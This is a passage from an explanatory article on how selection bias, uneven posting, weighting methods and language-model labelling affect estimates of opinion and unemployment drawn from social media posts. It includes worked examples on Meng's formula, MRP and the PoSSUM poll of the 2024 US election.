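Some groups may also be more likely than others to disclose unemployment. People under 20 were overrepresented among the unemployed users JoblessBERT found, and its estimates matched official figures poorly for people aged 40 and over. Demographic weights can correct for having too few older users, but not for older users who lose their jobs and don't post about it. Lee and colleagues found similar disclosure rates among users with and without a known location, but this doesn't show that rates are similar across ages or incomes. They can't directly measure the share of unemployed users who disclose it because they don't know which of the other users are unemployed.

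The Michigan index seems at first to contradict the argument for self-disclosure, since it counted phrases like "lost my job" and still failed. But most of it wasn't self-disclosure. Here are six of its ten phrase groups:

| Phrase group | Matches per million tweets | Correlation with the index |
|---|---|---|
| "unemployment" | 53.3 | 0.76 |
| "laid off" | 15.7 | 0.83 |
| "canned" | 8.9 | 0.68 |
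| "axed" | 3.3 | 0.65 |
| "lost * job" | 3.2 | 0.78 |
| "pink slip" | 1.3 | −0.11 |

The method gave common and rare phrases similar weight if they rose and fell together, so "canned" and "axed" mattered nearly as much as "lost * job", although they also appear in posts about canned food and axed television programmes. "Lost * job" included "lost his job", which could refer to a football manager in the news. Mentions of "unemployment" were about a third higher in weeks when the government published its monthly jobs report. The researchers removed that effect, but they couldn't remove the effect of every other news story. They suspected that a jump in "pink slip", an American term for a dismissal notice, came from a shoe advertisement starring the American football player Tom Brady.

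Other researchers have also mixed disclosure with other signals. Proserpio, Counts and Jain (2017), in *The Psychology of Job Loss*, identified over 230,000 US users who had lost or gained a job and used changes in their moods to predict unemployment. *Blending search queries with social media data to improve forecasts* (2021) counted words such as "unemployed" and "unemployment". Adding these counts to a model based on Google searches improved forecasts of future unemployment claims but not estimates of current ones. One suggested explanation was that people use Google privately when they need work, but use Twitter to express fear of losing their jobs. That fear might help predict future claims, but it doesn't measure how many people are out of work.

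Lee and colleagues' phrase list is closer to a fair test, because nearly all its phrases are in the first person. It improved forecasts from 2020 to 2022, long after the Michigan index had failed. This is consistent with self-disclosure being more reliable, but the two lists were tested in different years and with different models. Unemployment also changed far more in 2020 than in 2014, which makes a real signal easier to detect.

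It's also possible that Twitter users became more or less willing to talk about losing their jobs in 2014. A better classifier wouldn't have corrected for that, and JoblessBERT's forecasts would adapt slowly because the forecasting model is trained on four years of data at a time. Lee and colleagues' tweets go back to 2009, so they could calculate the JoblessBERT index for 2011 to 2015 and see whether it, too, diverges from claims in mid-2014. That would be more informative than another test on the pandemic, and it wouldn't require new data from X, which has become much harder to get.

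## Whose posts are counted?

A count of posts includes a person's opinion only if that person uses the platform, posts on it, mentions the topic, and does so where researchers can collect the post. Few people meet all four conditions. If those who do differ from everyone else on what researchers want to measure, the result has selection bias. The mix of people posting also changes over the years and sometimes overnight, so researchers tracking a trend can't subtract the bias as if it were constant. Collecting more posts doesn't solve the problem, since a sample of 2 million people with a barely noticeable bias may be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

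### Who uses the platforms?

In 2011, Alan Mislove and colleagues compared more than 3 million US Twitter accounts with census data. Users were concentrated in densely populated areas, and over 70% of those whose sex could be guessed from their first name were men. Six years later, Jonathan Mellon and Christopher Prosser used a random sample of the British population to compare Twitter and Facebook users with everyone else. Users were younger, better educated and more likely to support the Labour Party, but less likely to vote. These political differences mostly disappeared once Mellon and Prosser controlled for age, sex and education. However, many of the users they studied may rarely post, as is common on these platforms, so the same may not be true of the people who write most of the posts.

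The newest US figures come from the 2026 mail survey described at the start. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026), 84% of US adults use YouTube and 70% use Facebook. Most research on survey surrogates has used Twitter, and only 18% of adults now use X. The table compares X with Reddit and adds daily use of X, which Gottfried and Park (2025), in *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*, took from a separate survey:

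| Group | Use X, 2026 (%) | Use Reddit, 2026 (%) | Use X daily, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 18 | 25 | 10 |
| Aged 18–29 | 31 | 40 | 18 |
| Aged 65 and over | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Men | 23 | 27 | 15 |
| Women | 14 | 23 | 6 |
| High school or less | 14 | 12 | 9 |
| College graduates | 22 | 36 | 11 |
| Republicans and leaners | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Democrats and leaners | 19 | 32 | 9 |

Reddit use differs much more by party than X use does, and it also differs more between people with and without a degree. So the same method could give different answers on the two platforms even if nobody's opinion depended on where they posted. The newer text platforms have far fewer users. In 2025, 8% of adults used Threads, 4% used Bluesky and 3% used Truth Social. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to use Threads and Bluesky, while Republicans were more likely to use Truth Social.

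The party balance on X has also changed quickly. In 2023, 26% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans used it. In 2025, 19% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans did, and by 2026 the two shares were nearly equal. Subtracting the bias measured in 2023 from the 2025 results would have made them less accurate.

### A few people write most of the posts

Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* counted the tweets posted over three months in 2021 from the public accounts of 917 survey respondents who had shared their handles. The most active quarter of users wrote 97% of the tweets. Among the other three-quarters, the typical user posted nothing in an average month.

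If that pattern still holds on X, then out of every 1,000 US adults, about 180 use the platform and 45 of them produce nearly all the posts. In 2021, 49% of the tweets from this most active group were retweets and 33% were replies, so including or dropping retweets affects about half the data.

Posting is similarly concentrated on other platforms. On Reddit, 20% of the people who comment in a given month write 84% of the comments, and about half comment only once, according to *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025). Those figures leave out everyone who only reads. *Bootstrapping Social Networks* (2025) reports that about 10% of Bluesky's registered users were active on an average day in December 2024. *The Dawn of Decentralized Social Media* (2024) reports that active Bluesky users averaged 3.16 posts a day, but most posted much less and some posted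 several hundred times.

The concentration of posts matters more if heavy posters differ from other users. An earlier Pew Research Center study (2019) found only modest differences in many attitudes between heavy tweeters and other users, although the heavy tweeters were more likely to be women and to tweet about politics. In the 2021 study, 44% of heavy tweeters were under 30, compared with 20% of other users. Also, 77% of heavy tweeters said they used Twitter to express their opinions, compared with 29% of other users, so a count of opinions on Twitter mostly reflects people who use it for that purpose.

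### Who posts about politics?

Only a small part of the population posts about any one topic. The tweets in Jungherr and colleagues' study of the 2013 German election came from roughly one user for every 630 eligible voters.

*Online and Social Media Data As an Imperfect Continuous Panel Survey* (Diaz, Gamon and colleagues, 2016) analysed every English-language tweet that named Barack Obama or Mitt Romney in the last three months of the 2012 US presidential campaign. Men made up 46% of voters but wrote about 64% of the tweets. The tweet figure is approximate because the researchers had to infer users' sex. The most active 1% of users wrote 40% of the tweets, and the most active 10% wrote 70%.

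Those shares are enough to estimate how much information is lost because some users post more than others. Suppose the users were a perfect random sample of voters, and that users tweeted equally often within each of three groups: the top 1%, the next 9% and the remaining 90%. Tweets from a million users would then carry only as much information as one answer each from about 58,000 people, by the calculation pollsters use for unequal weights. That would still be a huge sample, so the loss of precision is a much smaller problem than the difference between people who tweet about politics and people who don't.

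*Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) compared how often people with different partisan feelings post about politics, using the American National Election Studies, which are large surveys of random samples of US citizens. Respondents rated both main parties from 0 to 100. On both Facebook and Twitter, people whose two ratings were furthest apart posted about politics most often, and moderates posted least. Political posting declined overall between 2020 and 2024, but on Twitter it became more closely linked to strong partisan feeling.

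Törnberg also estimated the party balance of the posts themselves by weighting each respondent from 0 (never posted) to 20 (posted several times a day). In 2020, Democratic voters' share of Twitter posts was about 45 percentage points higher than Republican voters' share. By 2024, Republican voters had a small lead, a swing of roughly 50 points. The Democrats' margin in the national popular vote fell by only about 6 points between those elections. A forecaster who had calibrated a Twitter measure in 2020 would have predicted a Republican landslide in 2024.

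The 50-point swing is a rough estimate, because it depends on people's memory of how often they posted, Törnberg's choice of weights and a fairly small number of frequent posters. But even half that swing would ruin a forecast. It would also be hard to spot from data on who uses X, because many Democrats kept reading the platform but posted much less, and its users as a whole still leaned slightly Democratic in 2024.

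### The mix changes around events

Diaz and colleagues found that the mix of people tweeting could also change from one day to the next. Tweets about the candidates rose roughly eight- to tenfold on the days of the three presidential debates, and many of the additional tweets came from people who didn't usually tweet about them. The share written by men fell by 8 percentage points from the day before the first debate to the day of the debate, and by 5 and 3 points for the second and third debates. Counting each user only once a day made the first two drops slightly larger, at 9 and 7 points.

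The sample became more balanced by sex during the debates but less balanced by region during the party conventions. People in the Mountain states, home to 7% of voters, usually wrote 6.6% of the tweets, but their share fell to around 5% during the conventions. The share from the Mid-Atlantic states, which were already overrepresented, rose.

Shifts in who tweets can look like changes in opinion. Suppose 45% of men's tweets and 55% of women's tweets favour Obama, and men write 68% of the tweets on Tuesday and 60% on Wednesday. Obama's share rises from 48.2% to 49.0% although nobody has changed their mind. The error is small because men and women don't differ much in this example. But if committed Obama supporters enjoy the debate and their share of tweets therefore rises by 8 points, his share of favourable tweets can rise by nearly 8 points. Something similar probably happened in Bovet and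 colleagues' data from 2016, where Clinton's share rose mainly when more of her supporters tweeted.

People also tweet different things during an event. The day before the first debate, 62% of the tweets about the candidates contained a link, but on the day of the debate only 12% did. Diaz and colleagues compare this to a survey that changes its questions from one day to the next. This is a particular problem for anyone who wants to use posts for their speed, because speed is most valuable just after a debate or a scandal, when the mix of people posting is changing most.

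### Do demographics explain the gap with polls?

Tweets from an unrepresentative group might still track that group's opinions accurately. Pasek and colleagues tested this on the Obama tweets and Gallup polls discussed earlier. They divided Gallup's respondents into 44 groups by traits such as age, party, education and income. They then looked for the weighted mix of groups whose approval of Obama best matched the tone of the tweets. They didn't allow negative weights, because a group can't write a negative number of tweets.

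The best mix gave the most weight to people with postgraduate education. It also included people who leaned Democratic, Black Americans, people without a high school diploma, and a small weight for people of other races. Here is how its approval compared with that of all respondents:

| Correlation with the tone of tweets | All respondents | Best mix of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed, whole period | 0.67 | 0.82 |
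| Long-term trend removed | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Average over one-year periods | 0.18 | 0.40 |

Demographics therefore seem to explain part of the gap between tweets and polls, but the match within a year is still weak. The more detailed mix described earlier did much better on all three measures, though chance could explain some of the improvement for either mix.

The method also can't identify who was tweeting. If strong Republicans wrote the same number of hostile tweets every week, those tweets could make up much of the data without affecting a correlation, which depends only on changes. Pasek and colleagues suggest a more direct test in which researchers survey people and read the same people's tweets. If their tweets about Obama turned negative when their approval fell, the main remaining problem would be who posts. If not, even a perfectly representative set of Twitter users would give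 the wrong answer.

### What researchers can collect

Researchers can usually collect only public posts. In *Why Social Media Data Don't Tell Us Very Much About Public Opinion*, an essay published by the Norwegian university NTNU, the media sociologist Melanie Magin says this is why so many of them use Twitter. In 2018, 83% of Norwegians had a Facebook profile and only 29% had one on Twitter, but tweets were much easier to get. Magin adds that researchers often can't tell which country a comment came from or whether a person wrote it, and that political parties delete hostile comments from their own pages. Researchers who use those pages to measure a party's popularity therefore see only the comments its staff left up.

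Private accounts are a smaller problem on Twitter. In the 2021 Pew study, 89% of the accounts were public, including most of those whose owners thought they were private or weren't sure.

The platform's data feed can remove more posts. Diaz and colleagues had the full stream of tweets, known as the firehose, but most researchers work with a sample or with a feed that limits how many posts they can download. A random sample has little effect on a percentage, although it may contain very few posts on a rare topic. Download limits are a more serious problem because they remove the most posts when people are posting the most. Pasek and colleagues could collect up to 40,000 tweets per hour. Few hours exceeded that limit, so it probably had little effect on their results, but the same limit could badly distort a count of posts on a busier topic.

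Suppose people write 200,000 tweets about candidate A and 50,000 about candidate B in the hour after a debate. A researcher who downloads each candidate's tweets separately, with a limit of 40,000, gets 40,000 for each, so candidate A's share of mentions appears to be 50% when it is really 80%. If the feed returns the earliest tweets instead of a random sample, the measured tone may be wrong too. Diaz and colleagues cite earlier research that found meaningful differences between limited feeds and the full stream, so two teams using the same search words and dates can get different results.

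### Why more posts don't solve the problem

It's tempting to think that a large enough collection must be accurate, however the people got into it. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for how wrong it can be:

error = ρ × √((*N* − *n*) / *n*) × σ

Here *N* is the size of the population and *n* is the number of people counted. σ is the standard deviation of the opinion in the population, which is 0.5 if half the people hold it. The important term is ρ (rho), the correlation between being counted and holding the opinion. It is zero if people who hold the opinion and people who don't are equally likely to be counted.

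The formula follows from simple algebra. Give each person a score *R* of 1 if the researcher counts them and 0 if not, and a score *G* of 1 if they hold the opinion and 0 if not. The share holding the opinion among those counted is the average of *R* × *G* divided by the average of *R*. Subtracting the true share, which is the average of *G*, leaves

error = (average of *R* × *G* − average of *R* × average of *G*) / average of *R*

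The numerator of this fraction is the covariance of *R* and *G*, which equals ρ times the product of their standard deviations. If *f* is the share of the population counted, *R* has an average of *f* and a standard deviation of √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing that standard deviation by the average gives √((1 − *f*) / *f*), or √((*N* − *n*) / *n*). The result holds however people came to be counted, as long as the researcher has recorded each person's opinion correctly.

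Now take a population of 200 million and suppose a researcher counts 2 million people once each, with ρ = 0.005 and σ = 0.5:

error = 0.005 × √(198 million / 2 million) × 0.5 = 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5 = 0.025

The estimate is wrong by 2.5 percentage points. The typical error for a random sample of *m* people is σ/√*m*, so a random sample of about 400 would be about as accurate (0.5/√400 = 0.025). The real error is 36 times the margin of ±0.07 points that the usual formula gives for 2 million people.

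A correlation of 0.005 is negligible in everyday terms. If half the population holds the opinion, it means that the researcher counts 1.05% of the people who hold it and 0.95% of those who don't, a difference too small to notice by looking at the data. Differences in who uses X are far larger. Men are more than one and a half times as likely to use it as women are, though a difference between groups only matters if it is related to the opinion.

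Doubling the collection to 4 million people would cut the error to 1.75 points if ρ stayed at 0.005. But if the researcher collects posts from twice as many people in the same way, counting 2.1% of one side and 1.9% of the other, ρ rises and the error stays at 2.5 points. The calculated margin of error still shrinks, so the researcher becomes more confident in the same wrong answer. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Size eventually helps, but only when a collection covers nearly everyone. With ρ at 0.005, counting 99% of the population would reduce the error to 0.025 points.

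Meng chose 0.005 because it was realistic. In a large survey before the 2016 US election, ρ for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005, meaning that his voters were slightly less likely to be counted as his voters. Meng could calculate this only once the election result was known. Nobody can calculate ρ from the data alone, because they include only people who were counted. A researcher who uses posts where no survey exists therefore can't directly measure the error.

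Posts are usually worse than this example, because researchers often count a person once for every post and sometimes misjudge what the person thinks.

### The vaccine surveys of 2021

Two very large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination show that selection can badly bias an estimate even when nobody has to interpret a post. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared them with official counts of US adults who had received a first dose. The larger, run by the Delphi research group with Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey had about 75,000. A third survey, by Axios and Ipsos, had only about 1,000.

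By late May 2021, the Delphi–Facebook survey put uptake at 70%, when the official figure was 53%, according to Harvard (2021). Household Pulse was 14 points too high. *Causal Modeling to Mitigate Selection Bias and Unmeasured Confounding* reports that the smallest survey was the most accurate, overestimating uptake by only 5 points. That is still more than its margin of error of about ±3 points, so it was biased too. But its users had much more reason to be cautious than users of the Delphi–Facebook survey, for which the usual formula would give a margin of ±0.2 points.

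A random sample of about nine people would typically have an error of 17 points. If we treat the published estimate as a simple average, Meng's formula gives a ρ of only about 0.01. Because so few Americans answered, vaccinated people needed to be only slightly more willing to answer, in absolute terms, for the error to be this large.

The same thing happened in India that year. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares a survey of Facebook users, which typically had 25,000 respondents, with a designed survey of 2,700. The Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 points, even after weighting, and the designed survey by 14.

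## Can weighting or language models correct for the people who are missing?

Pollsters who reach too many people of one kind give those people's answers less weight, and researchers can do the same with posts. Weighting works when the people who post think like similar people who don't, but it fails when opinion affects who posts. Researchers usually also have to guess each user's age, sex and other traits, and wrong guesses undo part of the correction. They can now also use language models to predict from a person's posts how that person would answer a questionnaire. In 2024 a poll of this kind was about as accurate as an average US pollster's, but nobody knows how much of that accuracy came from the posts.

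### Making the groups match the population

Post-stratification divides a sample into groups, measures opinion in each group, and combines the groups according to their real shares of the population:

estimate = sum over all groups of (share of the population × support among sampled members)

Suppose half the population is under 40 and half is over, and 60% of the younger half and 40% of the older half support a policy. True support is 50%. If 80% of the people who post are under 40, the raw figure is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56%. Weighting each half equally gives the correct figure, 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50%.

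The correction works here because older people who post have the same opinions as older people who don't, an assumption statisticians call ignorability. Weighting would help much less if older supporters were twice as likely to post as older opponents, with 80% of posters still under 40. Among every 100 older people there are 40 supporters and 60 opponents, but because supporters post at twice the rate, they would make up 80/140, or 57.1%, of older posters. The raw figure would then be 59.4%, and weighting would only lower it to 58.6%.

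If older supporters were three times as likely to post, weighting would make the estimate worse, raising it from 61.3% to 63.3%, because it would give more influence to older posters, whose opinions would be the least typical of their group. The researcher would get no warning, because the weighted sample would still have the right mix of ages. In Meng's formula, weighting by age removes only the part of the correlation between posting and opinion that age explains.

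Counting each person once can't help if opponents never post at all.

### When there are too many groups to fill

Adding more traits makes ignorability more plausible, but it quickly produces more groups than a sample can fill. *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (Cerina and Duch, 2025) divided US adults into 117,844 groups by state, sex, ethnicity, age, education, income and 2016 vote. One group was made up of about 198 Black men in Alabama aged 55 to 64 with no degree and a household income of $50,000 to $75,000 who had voted Republican. The main sample had only 4,459 Twitter users, so nearly all the groups were empty.

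Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) deals with this by fitting a statistical model to the whole sample. The model estimates how opinion varies with each trait and predicts opinion in every group, including groups with no one in the sample. MRP then weights each group's prediction by its census count to estimate the total.

Where a group has some data of its own, the model combines them with its prediction. A simplified version is

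group estimate = (*n* × the group's own figure + *k* × the prediction) / (*n* + *k*)

where *n* is the number of people sampled in the group and *k* determines how much the prediction counts. Suppose *k* is 16, the prediction is 50% and three of the four people sampled in a group support the policy. The estimate is (4 × 75 + 16 × 50) / 20 = 55%. With 400 people and the same 75% support, it would be 74%. Real models estimate the equivalent of *k* from the data.

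MRP therefore keeps four people from having too much influence on an estimate, but it can make unusual places look too average. It still depends on ignorability, because its estimates for people who don't post are based only on similar people who do.

### The Xbox polls

A badly skewed sample can still produce good estimates if it is adjusted statistically. During the 2012 US presidential campaign, Wei Wang, David Rothschild, Sharad Goel and Andrew Gelman polled people through the Xbox games console. Men made up 93% of the sample, and 65% of respondents were aged 18 to 29, compared with 19% of voters in the exit poll. After adjustment with multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), the estimates were in line with those of leading poll analysts.

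Xbox users answered a direct question about how they would vote, and also gave their age, sex, race, education, state, party and 2008 vote. The researchers could therefore find the few older women in the sample and give their answers more weight. Past vote was especially useful because it let them correct directly for having too many supporters of one party.

Posts usually provide neither the answers nor the traits, so researchers have to infer both. Answers alone aren't enough for weighting. *X polls skew political realities of US presidential elections* (Grabowicz, 2024) reports that a 2024 poll by Elon Musk on X, with over 5 million votes, put Donald Trump ahead of Kamala Harris by 73% to 27%. Trump won the national popular vote by only about 1.5 percentage points, and nobody could weight the poll because X doesn't reveal who voted.

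### How do researchers guess who is posting?

Researchers infer users' traits from their names, profile pictures, words and the accounts they follow, but each of these clues is missing for many people. Barberá (2016), in *Less is more?*, found that 44% of 250,000 randomly chosen US Twitter users gave no first name that appeared in the government's baby-name records.

To train a better classifier, Barberá matched Twitter users to public voter records in 15 states. A user counted as a match only if exactly one voter had the same full name and county. This identified 233,132 people, or 13.2% of the users in those states. Their voter records could include age, sex, race and party, and home values provided a rough guide to income. Barberá then trained software to predict these traits from users' words, emoji, profile descriptions and the well-known accounts they followed.

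The matched users had registered to vote, used their real names and tweeted with their location switched on, so the software may be less accurate for anonymous users. People with unusual names were also easier to match.

The published accuracy of tools that infer users' traits varies a lot by trait. Barberá cites a 2015 classifier by Chen and co-authors that was right 88% of the time for gender, 79% for ethnicity and 67% for age. Lee and colleagues used a newer tool for their unemployment index. Its average F1 score was 0.91 for gender but only 0.52 for age group, and they could apply it only to the 67% of users with a usable profile picture. They assigned traits to the other users at random, in the same proportions as among users whose traits they had inferred.

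Mistakes like these weaken the correction even if they have nothing to do with opinion. Go back to the first example, where weighting by age turned 56% into the correct 50%. Suppose software puts 20% of each age group in the wrong one:

| Age group according to the software | Share of posters (%) | Actually under 40 (%) | Support (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 68 | 94 | 58.8 |
| Over 40 | 32 | 50 | 50.0 |

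Half of the people labelled as over 40 are really younger, because there were so many more young people to mislabel. Weighting the two groups equally gives 54.4%, so most of the original error remains. Random assignment has a similar effect. If the software labelled 67% of users correctly and gave the rest random ages, the weighted figure would be about 52%.

Weighting made JoblessBERT's unemployment forecasts considerably more accurate, so software's guesses about users' traits can be useful even when some are wrong. Wrong guesses are a bigger problem when they depend on users' opinions, for instance if the software is more likely to mislabel conservatives as white.

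### Filling in a questionnaire from someone's tweets

Cerina and Duch collected tweets that mentioned Trump or Biden during the 2020 US presidential campaign and used GPT-3.5 to infer both the opinions and the traits of the users who posted them. They gave the model each user's name, profile description and ten tweets, and it classified the user by age group, sex, ethnicity, income, education, 2016 vote and 2020 vote. They used a separate prompt to identify the user's state.

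The researchers also paid online workers to label the same sample. For the 3,537 users in the published comparison, the model and the workers agreed on the 2020 vote 81% of the time (κ = 0.64). It was much harder to tell whether someone would vote than which side they were on. When the model and the workers both chose one of the two main candidates, they agreed 97% of the time, but of the 354 people the workers thought would stay at home, the model agreed on only 71.

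Income was worse. Cerina and Duch estimated that replacing a human labeler with the model would move about 590 of every 1,000 users into the top income bracket, above $100,000. They didn't know the users' real incomes, so they couldn't say how much of the difference was due to model error. But the two sets of labels would produce very different weights.

MRP couldn't correct the bias that arises when one candidate's supporters are more likely to tweet than similar supporters of the other, so Cerina and Duch also adjusted their estimates using national polls. Suppose 60% of sampled users support a candidate, but polls put support at 50%. The odds of support are 1.5 to 1 in the sample and 1 to 1 in the polls, so the researcher divides every group's odds by 1.5. A group with 75% support, or odds of 3 to 1, drops to 2 to 1, or 67%. The national level of support therefore comes mostly from the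 polls, and the tweets mainly help estimate differences between groups and states.

These are the errors for each state's margin between the two main parties:

| Method | RMSE (points) |
|---|---|
| Twitter users labelled by GPT-3.5, ten tweets each | 6 |
| Twitter users labelled by GPT-3.5, five tweets each | 10 |
| Twitter users labelled by online workers | 11 |
| FiveThirtyEight forecast | 5 |
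| 2016 result plus the actual national swing | 3 |

The last method used the true national swing, which nobody knew before the election. Still, it shows how well a forecaster can do by shifting every state the same amount.

GPT-3.5 had another unfair advantage because its training data ran until September 2021 and could have included the election result. Cerina and Duch doubt that this explains its accuracy, since the model assessed each user separately and wasn't told that its answers would be used in a national estimate. It also did much worse with only five tweets per user, although its training data was the same. That suggests the tweets mattered, but the five-tweet sample also had seven times as many users, so the amount of text may not explain the whole difference.

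### The 2024 election

A live test avoids this problem. Cerina and Duch (2024), in *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll*, published PoSSUM's first estimates before the election. PoSSUM, short for "Protocol for Surveying Social-media Users with Multimodal LLMs", uses a language model that can read both text and profile pictures. The September poll estimated 301 electoral votes for Trump and 237 for Harris. Trump won 312 to 226.

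Cerina (2025), in *PoSSUM*, describes the full set of five polls. Each worked as follows:

1. Searches found X users who had recently posted about the candidates or about topics trending that week. The second search was meant to reach people with less interest in politics.
2. GPT-4o removed organisations, bots and people outside the United States. It then estimated each person's traits, and the program kept people only from groups that were still short of members.
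3. The program downloaded more of each person's recent tweets, and GPT-4o filled in the questionnaire. It answered the questions about voting under four different sets of instructions, and the most common answer counted.
4. MRP converted the answers into national and state estimates.

PoSSUM's final poll covered about 1,050 users between 17 and 26 October and picked the right winner in 50 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, D.C.), missing only Nevada. Predicting that every state would vote as it had in 2020 would already have been right in 45. PoSSUM estimated that the national margin had moved 2.5 points towards Trump since 2020. Applying that shift to every state's 2020 margin would also have picked 50 winners, missing Michigan instead of Nevada.

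PoSSUM's RMSE for the state margins was 7.3 points, while repeating the 2020 margins would have given an error of about 5. In the seven swing states, PoSSUM was more accurate than that baseline, with an error of about 3 points compared with almost 4. Its 90% intervals were too narrow, containing only 61% of the state results.

PoSSUM was about as accurate as the average pollster in the states where both had polled. Its error was 1.1 points lower than YouGov's but 2.2 points higher than AtlasIntel's. This is a good result for an automated poll that didn't interview anyone, although PoSSUM's model also used past election results.

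The results for individual groups were much less consistent. This table gives the estimated shift in the margin towards Trump since 2020. The comparison is with the actual result for the country as a whole and with an average of other polls for each group:

| Group | PoSSUM (points) | Comparison (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| Men | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Women | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| White voters | 1.9 | 3.9 |
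| Black voters | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Hispanic voters | 1.1 | 18.9 |

PoSSUM almost completely missed the shift among Hispanic voters, which probably contributed to its mistake in Nevada. Cerina suspects that GPT-4o labelled many right-leaning Hispanic users as white, partly because it treated support for Republicans as a sign that a user wasn't from a minority. If so, the remaining Hispanic sample would have been too Democratic, and weighting it correctly couldn't have fixed that.

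### How much did the model already know?

GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so the model couldn't have memorised the 2024 result. But the data contained a great deal about how different kinds of Americans vote, and the model could use this information when a person's tweets revealed little.

Cerina asked the language model to rate how speculative each answer was, from 0 when the profile and tweets gave clear evidence to 100 when they gave none. Of the 4,982 users in the five polls, 2,814 (56%) had a score above 80 for at least one trait that the statistical model needed. A user could be counted in the 56% because their income was speculative, even if their tweets made their vote obvious, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the estimate was guesswork. The language model also produced these scores itself, and Cerina didn't check them against users' real traits.

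Removing these users made the state estimates less accurate overall, partly because it left only 377 people in the final poll. But Cerina argues that the guesses must also have contained useful information, because adding pure noise would not have improved the estimates. Removing the speculative users did, however, reduce the bias against Republicans.

The model's outdated knowledge also seems to have made the estimates worse. PoSSUM overestimated Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s share of the vote by an average of 3.6 points per state. Kennedy was polling well when the model's training ended, but he later endorsed Trump, and the prompts didn't mention this. Cerina offers other explanations, including that X attracts people with unusual political views.

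Past results also entered the estimates more directly. One of the four sets of instructions included the state's 2020 result, and the statistical model used both state results and each person's inferred past vote. The published tests don't separate these contributions from what the tweets added. Cerina acknowledges that the language model might have done as well with only a list of demographic traits. A future poll could test this by running the same procedure with and without the tweets. The survey of tweeters that Pasek and colleagues proposed would also show how often a model fills in the questionnaire correctly.

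Newer models would probably make fewer labelling mistakes, but researchers still couldn't use them to tell whether X users differ from people of the same age, income and past vote who don't use X. Cerina and Duch acknowledge this limitation.

### Asking a language model directly

In tests published in 2026, language models were often inaccurate when asked what the public thinks without being given any posts. This approach might appeal to pollsters if models' estimates from posts rely largely on prior knowledge.

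Parikh and colleagues examined daily predictions that language models had made during the 2024 campaign. All nine versions with usable answers overestimated how many people viewed Harris favourably. The median prediction was about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o predicted more than 80%. Internet access didn't reliably make the predictions more accurate. The models had to predict an exit poll of voters, while some comparison polls covered all adults, but that difference is unlikely to explain such large errors. Errors for Trump were smaller, at about 5 to 10 points.

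How accurately a language model estimates survey answers depends heavily on how it is asked. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans. For each of 20 groups, they had the model play a member of the group 20 times, and separately asked it once for the percentage of the group choosing each answer. Asking for percentages was more accurate in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. When the model played individuals, its answers were far too similar to one another.

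This was a fairly easy test, partly because the groups included labels such as "very liberal", which already reveal a lot about someone's policy views. The survey had also come out before the model's training ended, so its training data might have included some of the results.

Language models have more information about a person when they receive some of that person's real survey answers and predict the rest. *LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) tested this approach on two surveys about automated and light electric vehicles, comparing three models with simple methods that reused a person's answer to a similarly worded question. The models were usually more accurate, but their accuracy fell as they received fewer real answers, and in one survey it fell to the level of the simple methods.

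Extra information doesn't always help either. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that adding voter records and people's other attitudes, and using a better model, improved predictions of their vote in the 2026 midterms but worsened predictions of Trump's approval rating. Verasight sells surveys, so it has an interest in showing that simulated respondents fall short, but the academic researchers found similar results.

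Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that models had trouble estimating opinion in rarer groups. The predictions could also change dramatically when the models were given the same information in a different order. The trouble with rarer groups matters because they often have too few posts to measure, which is when a researcher would most want to use a model.

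## Why do measures built on posts stop working?

To turn posts into an estimate, researchers fit a formula to past data. The formula stays accurate only while people keep posting in the same way, which they rarely do for long. Users come and go, words change meaning, companies redesign their platforms, and researchers can lose access to the data. The best-documented failure is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from searches instead of posts. It matched official figures closely at first, but missed the start of the 2009 pandemic and overestimated the peak of the 2012–13 season by more than 70%.

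### What a fitted formula assumes

The number of people a researcher finds disclosing a condition is roughly

people with the condition × share who use the platform × share of those who post about it × share of those posts that the researcher finds

Suppose 10 million people are unemployed, 20% of them use the platform, 1% of those mention being unemployed in a given week, and software finds 75% of the mentions, so the count is 15,000. A few years later, 10 million people are still unemployed, but 16% of them use the platform and 1.5% of those mention being unemployed. The same software now counts 18,000 mentions, and a formula based on the first count gives 12 million unemployed. The usual correction, dividing by the number of users, would make the error larger. If the platform has lost a fifth of all its users, the count per user has risen by 50%, because the loss of users had offset part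 of the rise in disclosure.

Changes in language affect the last term. A word list that counts "positive" as good news would have misclassified posts by millions of people who wrote in 2020 that they had tested positive for COVID-19.

A redesign can also change a score without any change in opinion. In O'Connor and colleagues' method, one positive or negative word is enough to label a tweet, so longer tweets are more likely to get each label. If 5% of words are positive, 3% are negative, and the average tweet has 12 words, about 46% of tweets will count as positive and 31% as negative, a ratio of 1.50. In 2017 Twitter doubled its limit from 140 to 280 characters. Most tweets didn't double in length, but if they had, 71% would count as positive and 52% as negative, and the ratio would fall to 1.37, which would look like a sudden loss of confidence in the economy.

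News coverage changes how many people post about a subject. For example, President Trump's positive COVID-19 test prompted other people to disclose their own infections. This effect usually fades within days or weeks, while the effect of a platform redesign lasts until the next redesign.

### Google Flu Trends

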